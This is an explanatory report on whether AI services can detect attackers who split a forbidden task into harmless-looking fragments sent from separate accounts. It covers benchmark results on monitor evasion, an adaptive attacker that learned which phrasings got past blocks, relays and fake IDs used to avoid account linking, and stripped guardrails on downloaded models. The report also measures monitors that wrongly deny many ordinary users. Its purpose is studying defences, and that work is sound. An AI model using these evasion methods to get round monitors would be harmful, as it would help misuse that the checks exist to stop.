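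On the new families, the same monitor stopped nearly every attack, but only by denying almost two-thirds of the matched requests. Badly chosen thresholds were not the main reason for such results. When Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds again using the new families' results, attacks still succeeded 96.29% of the time against the best policy with a 1% limit, and 60.25% of the time with a 10% limit.

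No policy could have done very well within the limits if every ordinary user had a fresh account. One per cent of the 11,393 requests is about 114, and every piece has at least ten matched requests. Even an ideal defender who gave up on the tasks with the most matched requests could therefore stop at most about one in eight of the 91 tasks.

The researchers gave the exact ledger the true list of which piece each request was for, but it still either denied matched requests or missed attacks. With a single record for the whole service, it stopped every attack but denied 22% of matched requests, because it added up pieces that had gone to different people. With a separate record for each account, it denied nobody, but every attacker who used fresh accounts succeeded. A hypothetical policy given information about who combined the answers stopped every attack without denying any benign requests.

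Some of the 22% came from having to decide in real time, before it was clear which piece would be the rarest. As a result, the monitor sometimes blocked a more popular piece. With hindsight, a defender could have stopped the same attacks by denying about 17% of the matched requests.

To check that the benchmark could register a defence that works, Sun and colleagues also ran a test more favourable to the defences, in which the attacks carried a signal that a policy could learn. Within the limits, the word-pattern filter let 8.75% of attacks succeed on average, and matching to known pieces let none. After one retry, both figures rose to nearly 99%. On the new families, with the largest number of matched requests for each fragment, attacks succeeded against every policy within the limits more than 99% of the time on the first attempt and 100% on the second.

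### Recognising the piece but not the person

The monitors could often identify what a request was for. Of the eight scores that Sun and colleagues examined, five distinguished requests for protected pieces from ordinary chat traffic with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. But the same scores performed close to chance (0.5) at distinguishing the attacker's original fragments from matched benign requests, with every AUC in the final analysis between 0.49 and 0.54.

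These results explain the table. A monitor with a low threshold can find nearly everyone who wants a protected piece, but it denies them all. With a higher threshold it denies fewer people, but attackers get through at almost the same rate as others who want the piece. Over 1,381 settings on the new families, policies typically blocked the attacker's fragments only about 1.03 times as often as matched requests. The cumulative monitor did better, with a typical ratio of 1.6, but never within the limits.

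Judging several requests together was harder than recognising one. A larger model, with 35 billion parameters, judged whether small sets of requests were enough to complete a protected task. Its AUC was 0.76, and catching every complete set meant also flagging 48% of the incomplete ones. Better models could improve on this, but a complete set still isn't an attack unless the answers go to the same people.

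### Doubts about the test

The AUCs near 0.5 come from a corrected analysis. Every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters, which the attacker's original fragments lacked. Several scores could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly, with AUCs up to 0.9999, regardless of the rest of the text. When the researchers removed the shared background text, the difference disappeared. The flaw didn't reveal the attacker in the main test, because the attacker's part rotated among the requests.

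The test was harder for some of the monitors because they read only the start of each request. Four of them used a language model that read only the first 400 characters, and in all but three of the 2,491 matched test requests, the question began after that point. The adapted TwinGate read even less, at most about 5% of a typical request. After the researchers repaired it, TwinGate recognised protected pieces better, but nearly every request still looked so similar to an earlier one that no threshold worked within both limits.

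The four monitors also used a model with only two billion parameters, because a planned test with a 35-billion-parameter model would have cost too much. The table is therefore weak evidence about how well a carefully built monitor with a strong model would interpret requests. Such a monitor might come closer to the ideal defender, but it could outperform the ideal defender only if attackers and ordinary users differed in a way the theory rules out.

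The result depends mainly on that assumption. The rotation makes requests from attackers and ordinary users indistinguishable by design, so the experiment doesn't show that they would be indistinguishable in practice. The AUCs near 0.5 are some evidence that the wording reveals little about who sent a request, but models wrote the matched requests by reworking the fragments, so the resemblance isn't surprising. Programmers doing real work might write quite different requests.

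Three scores could partly distinguish requests written by the attacker's model from those written by another model, though they rated the attacker's as less suspicious. A defender who noticed this could reverse the scores, and the attacker could then change how the requests were written. The theory describes how this contest ends if the attacker can copy ordinary requests perfectly, but it doesn't show that real attackers can do so.

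The tasks are also limited to programming, which suits this kind of test because a computer can check whether each piece works, but the results may not carry over to biology or fraud. The success rates are not forecasts for a real attacker. They cover only tasks that had already worked without a defence, which excludes 47% of those screened, and a task counts as complete as soon as the service has released every piece. There are only 11 new families, so the figures for them are rough.

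The largest unknown is how many ordinary users want each fragment. When each fragment had only one matched request, the cumulative monitor held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, and the ledger with a separate judge held it to 65%. After five attempts, attack success rose to 84% and 100%, respectively. Some dangerous tasks may well need a fragment that almost nobody else wants, and the formula implies that a service can guard against those tasks while refusing few ordinary users.

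A company might instead measure the denials as a share of all benign traffic. In one of the traffic mixes, matched requests made up only 0.061% of benign requests. Denying a quarter of them, as the exact ledger did on the new families, would affect about 0.016% of benign traffic, which sounds acceptable. Sun and colleagues object that this makes the defence look less harmful than it is by averaging over people who never wanted the pieces. The objection is fair, because security engineers would lose a quarter of such requests, but a company could still decide that preventing a grave enough harm was worth it. It would first need something like the exact ledger's perfect list of tasks and pieces, which no company has.

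### Why earlier monitors did better

The favourable results for monitoring across accounts don't have to conflict with this one, because those tests included few ordinary users who wanted the same pieces as the attacker. Brown and colleagues instructed their monitors to refuse puzzles from computer security competitions and allow ordinary software work. The monitors could therefore do well by recognising security work, a kind of recognition that Sun and colleagues also found to work well.

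TwinGate had a similar advantage. Sun and colleagues took its harmful tasks from safety benchmarks and its benign ones from general instruction collections, so it could rely on subject matter to tell them apart. They also argue that an attacker runs out of usable fragments, since each new one has to differ enough from all those already in the database. But the database would also increasingly shut out ordinary users who need the same fragments, and they don't account for this.

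Experiments on retrieval, the step in which a monitor looks for related past requests, support this explanation. Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to find other fragments of the same task in a collection of 50,000 real chat messages. The closest match belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. Adding the fragments of 24 other tasks lowered the rate to 91.0%. When they instead added, for each fragment, five requests that looked similar but served a different aim, the rate fell to 77.2%.

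Liao and colleagues compared five embedding models on a collection that included both unrelated requests and similar requests with a different purpose. The models found the right task for only 51% to 62% of harmful fragments, against 88% to 96% of benign ones. Similar requests with a different purpose therefore seem to confuse retrieval much more than a large volume of unrelated traffic does. The study measured retrieval, not blocking, and its similar requests didn't have to ask for exactly the same thing as the fragments.

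The theory and the earlier tests also differ on retries. In the theory, retries help only the attacker, whereas in the tests they helped both monitors, because each failed attempt gave them more to match against. The difference again comes from the ordinary users. A series of failed attempts is useful evidence if mostly attackers produce one, but it proves very little if ordinary users who want the same piece also rephrase and try again after a wrong block. Brown and colleagues claim only partial protection, and write that their method "does not solve distributed cyber misuse".

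### Evidence from real chat logs

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to Sun and colleagues' proof or an independent replication of their benchmark. In the closest independent work, Khilar studies groups of accounts that secretly copy a model's abilities and finds a similar limit in a different way.

Suppose that in one week out of ten, some group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the attackers would. The monitor can't tell the two groups apart, so if it may raise a false alarm in only 1% of weeks, it can flag this behaviour no more than about a tenth of the time. It therefore catches at most 10% of the attacks.

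Khilar also considers attackers who resemble ordinary users closely but not perfectly. Even a small difference adds up, and the number of weeks a monitor needs to detect it is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the weekly difference, where α is the false alarm rate. With an α of 1%, detection takes about nine weeks if the difference is 0.5 nats a week, and about 92 weeks if it is 0.05 nats. A company copying a model may keep going for that long, but someone who needs only three answers can finish in an afternoon.

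The experiments on real messages were more encouraging for defenders. In 17 weeks of data that Khilar held out until the end, the monitors caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Campaigns that escaped every detector passed on at most 42% as much skill as an easily detected one, so blending in made copying much less effective. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, blending in doesn't reduce what the attacker gains, because every matched request gets an answer that passes the same tests.

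However, the attackers controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's tests, far more than they would on a large service. Harmless groups could also look just like attackers. When Khilar simulated users running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks.

### Can attackers stay unlinked?

The proof applies only if the service can't connect the attacker's accounts. A September 2026 joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, about Chinese companies that copy American AI models, suggests that this is at least partly realistic. It describes resellers that automatically hide information about their users, systems that switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and teams that share subscriptions bought in bulk, so that a single account serves many people. The companies were copying models' abilities rather than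 assembling forbidden tasks, but someone with a decomposed request could use the same services.

Anthropic reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Attackers with enough money can evidently get as many accounts as they need. Anthropic still linked these accounts to the campaigns, and the scale probably helped, since each account averaged nearly 700 exchanges. Someone who needs only three answers and requests each from a different account gives the company much less to compare.

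## Evidence and limits from outside the request log

Besides using its request log, a service can check who opened an account, charge for the account, reserve some answers for vetted users, or ask another company what it has seen. Sun and colleagues mention measures like these as ways around their own proof, because the measures add information about who receives the answers or restrict what one person can do with those answers. They also warn that such measures reduce legitimate users' access and that attackers can pay to evade them.

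### Tying accounts to people

If a service requires a passport for every account, it can link an attacker's three accounts, and its monitor can check the requests for A, B and C together.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur explained why a system that counts accounts fails when accounts are easy to create. He studied peer-to-peer networks, which keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. The copies offer no protection if one machine holds them all under different names. Requiring each participant to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a hard puzzle, doesn't fully solve the problem. A machine with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten participants, or as any number if the tests happen at different times. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a central authority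 that vouches for each identity can prevent one machine from posing as many.

An AI company can check users by sending a code to a phone, but this tests for a resource that an attacker can rent. It can also ask for a passport, which relies on the issuing state as a central authority. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check of this second kind, in which users show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this only in some cases, such as when someone wants certain capabilities. OpenAI introduced a check for its API in 2025, but an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that it verified the organisation and not each user.

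Attackers can get around both kinds of check. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, handle payments and produce fake IDs. If a fake ID fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person, so the account belongs to a verified person who never uses it.

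A thief can also use somebody else's identity. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have identified the key's owner, not the criminals. Friends who pool their answers can all pass identity checks under their real names.

ID checks can burden honest users. When Anthropic introduced them in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic uses them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, never to train models. People without a standard document may be unable to pass, because Anthropic rejects digital IDs and temporary paper ones.

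A service could tell users apart while learning less about them. Sun and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving credentials, which could let users prove, for example, that they are distinct people without giving their names. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. An agent would present the credential of a registered legal entity, and only investigators could require the name of the person behind it. Even with names hidden, a monitor would still need to link each user's requests to each other.

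### How companies have linked fraudulent accounts

The best evidence about large account networks comes from distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic traced three distillation campaigns to Chinese AI companies, it used much more than the wording of the requests. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced the request metadata to particular researchers. Moonshot's accounts came in several types and used different access routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

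Relay servers make this kind of linking harder. A relay pools many AI accounts and gives customers its own keys, so the AI company sees only the relay. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. The initial 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so blocking one host would leave most of them running.

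Several people can share an account behind a relay, and a relay could also spread one person's requests over several accounts. Checking the account holder's passport helps with neither problem. Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the affected AI companies, and a company that recognises a relay at least knows not to treat the account as one person. But the relays' customers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as companies copying models, and their ordinary requests make an attacker's requests harder to spot. According to Uren, some relays also sell the logs.

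Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences against mass copying have cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. That would seriously damage a campaign that needs millions of answers. But an attacker with a decomposed request may need only three answers, and if the methods had stopped 99% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, about 160,000 would still have got through.

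### Making accounts and retries expensive

Prices and rate limits have the same weakness. If an account costs $20, a campaign with 24,000 accounts costs $480,000, while an attacker who needs three accounts pays $60. A limit of 50 requests per account would force someone who wants 16 million answers to open 320,000 accounts, but it wouldn't affect an attacker who sends only three fragments.

An account can also cost much less than the official price. Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% less than Anthropic charges, partly because resellers collect free sign-up credits in bulk. Companies offer these credits to attract new customers, but the credits also give attackers a reason to open new accounts. Ending them would be an easy first step, though it would mostly affect people who want to try the service.

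A waiting period could make new accounts less useful to attackers. OpenAI already imposes a 48-hour wait on people who recover a locked account under its strictest security setting. A similar delay before anyone could use a new account to ask about sensitive subjects would stop impatient attackers, but others could open accounts months in advance, and resellers would probably keep a stock of old ones.

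Limiting retries has a stronger justification, because attackers learn from them. Sun and colleagues tested an automated attacker that saw only whether the service had allowed or blocked each request. It learned which ways of asking got through and raised its success rate to 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that always used the same approach. A service could slow this learning by suspending an account after a few blocks. But the attacker can continue from a new account, while an ordinary user who rephrases a wrongly blocked question may lose their only account.

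### Verified access to sensitive answers

A company can reserve its riskiest answers for people who prove they have a legitimate use for them, instead of checking everybody. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who prove they defend computer systems.

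The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. The lower tier, Blue, reduces refusals on some models, but users need the higher tier, Red, to get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra. For individual access, OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5.2.

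Verified access directly addresses the problem of matched benign requests, because it gives the service information about the sender that the request doesn't contain. Suppose 20 ordinary users want the rarest piece of a task, and 18 of them have verified access. If the service refuses that piece to everyone without verified access, it stops every unverified attacker and wrongly denies two ordinary users instead of 20.

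The calculation works only if the service recognises the piece as sensitive and most people who need it are willing to verify their identity. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, might accept an ID check. As with Wybitul's proposal, anyone can still get help with a task made entirely of everyday pieces.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that an identity check connects a real person to the account, and a security key then protects later logins from thieves. Neither the check nor the key controls what that person does with the answers. OpenAI forbids approved users from extending their access to customers or other outsiders, but it can't stop someone from copying text off the screen.

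The programme also excludes people with good reasons to use it. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individual applicants must be adults. If OpenAI turns someone down, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed access from some Blue users because of a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. VPNCentral's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense* reports that the company plans to favour organisations that protect large numbers of users, so independent researchers may have lower priority.

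OpenAI answers that verification lets it help more defenders than it otherwise could. In April 2026 it wrote that the programme should reflect the breadth of people and organisations who do defensive work, with safeguards that get stronger as models become more capable. This is a reasonable argument for a tiered system over a ban, but it does little for a researcher who can't join any tier and still gets refusals.

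### Limiting what an agent can do

A model working as an agent can run programs, change files and contact other computers. Whoever controls the environment can restrict those actions without guessing what the user wants. For example, an agent in a sandbox, an environment with no outside connection, could write and test three pieces of code but couldn't use them against a target.

The environment can also provide evidence. In the *Hidden in Plain Sight* tests, the agent's conversations were separate, but its changes accumulated in one place, where a monitor that inspected the files could have found the pieces together. Sun and colleagues accept that a trusted record of what a program did can add information that their proof doesn't cover.

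OpenAI's conditions for its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model apply some of these ideas. An organisation needs separate approval for the model, must use it within a designated project, and can connect only from network addresses on an approved list. Someone who stole the organisation's key would therefore also need access to its network. OpenAI also requires users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, which is harder to enforce because a request doesn't show who owns the target.

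These limits do little if the attacker controls the environment. Someone who receives three pieces of code as text can run them on another machine, and someone who wants a chemical procedure needs no tools from the model. The restrictions also make agents less useful to honest customers. A security team may need an agent to contact systems that a cautious sandbox would block.

### Keeping a history without reading it

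A monitor can't link a request to earlier ones that the service has deleted. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually. An attacker with such an account therefore faces only defences that don't take earlier interactions into account.

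Providers keep other customers' records for a limited time. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, by default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain models. An attacker who knows the period can wait until the record of A is deleted before asking for B.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for customers who previously had no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objected that the rule overrode existing agreements and that Anthropic was deciding what risk was acceptable without any real public governance.

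The strongest privacy objection is that a monitor has to examine many ordinary questions to find a few attacks. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An attacker might do this, but so might the company's own security staff during routine work.

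Anthropic says its employees can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days but can keep flagged ones longer. When attacks are rare, most flags are probably wrong, so many of the conversations it keeps longer may come from innocent users.

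CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes how Anthropic changed its policy after business customers objected. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026, but eligible customers could use Fable without retention until a replacement was ready.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns over a rolling period and send any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also prevents OpenAI's employees from accessing the content, but it sends OpenAI a signal with the type and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI already requires this system for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber without data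 retention.

Both designs show that a monitor can have a history without the AI company's staff reading it. Sending warnings to the customer makes sense when the suspect is one of the customer's employees or someone with a stolen key. If the customer is the attacker, the warning goes to the attacker, and OpenAI's signal gives the AI company a better chance to act. Neither announcement explains how a monitor would connect fragments held in different customers' storage.

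### Sharing information between companies

An attacker can also send each fragment to a different provider. Those who copy models on a large scale already use several providers at once. According to MeriTalk, the joint advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI listed six Chinese companies that had used American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Anthropic shares technical indicators of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It identified some campaigns partly because other companies had seen the same people on their own services. OpenAI has called for companies and government to exchange such information faster. Uren is unimpressed by information sharing as a response, and expects the grey market to adapt to anything short of a ban because it is so lucrative.

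Sharing has a more basic limit for decomposed requests. A company can pass on a network address or a payment detail once it suspects someone, but a company that receives only the request for A has no reason to. If A, B and C went to three different companies, the companies could connect them only by comparing the requests or identities of people they didn't suspect. That would intrude much more on privacy than sharing details of known attackers, and a mistaken flag could lock someone out of several services instead of one.

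### Models that keep no log

None of these measures works on a model that the attacker has downloaded. The developer has no log of the requests and can't ask the user for a passport or suspend an account. Removing the file from a website doesn't delete the copies people already have. Someone with a copy can also remove the model's refusals. *How to Count AIs* describes a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that members of the public had stripped of most of its guardrails.

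Checks on rented computers would help only partly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify large customers and their projects, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The proposal targets the computing power needed to train a frontier model. Running a finished model takes far less, and an attacker with suitable hardware doesn't need a cloud company.

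Distillation connects this gap to the account networks. Anthropic warns that if companies release copied models openly, dangerous capabilities could spread beyond any government's control. OpenAI expects advanced cyber capabilities to spread in any case and plans to give trusted defenders broad access to them.
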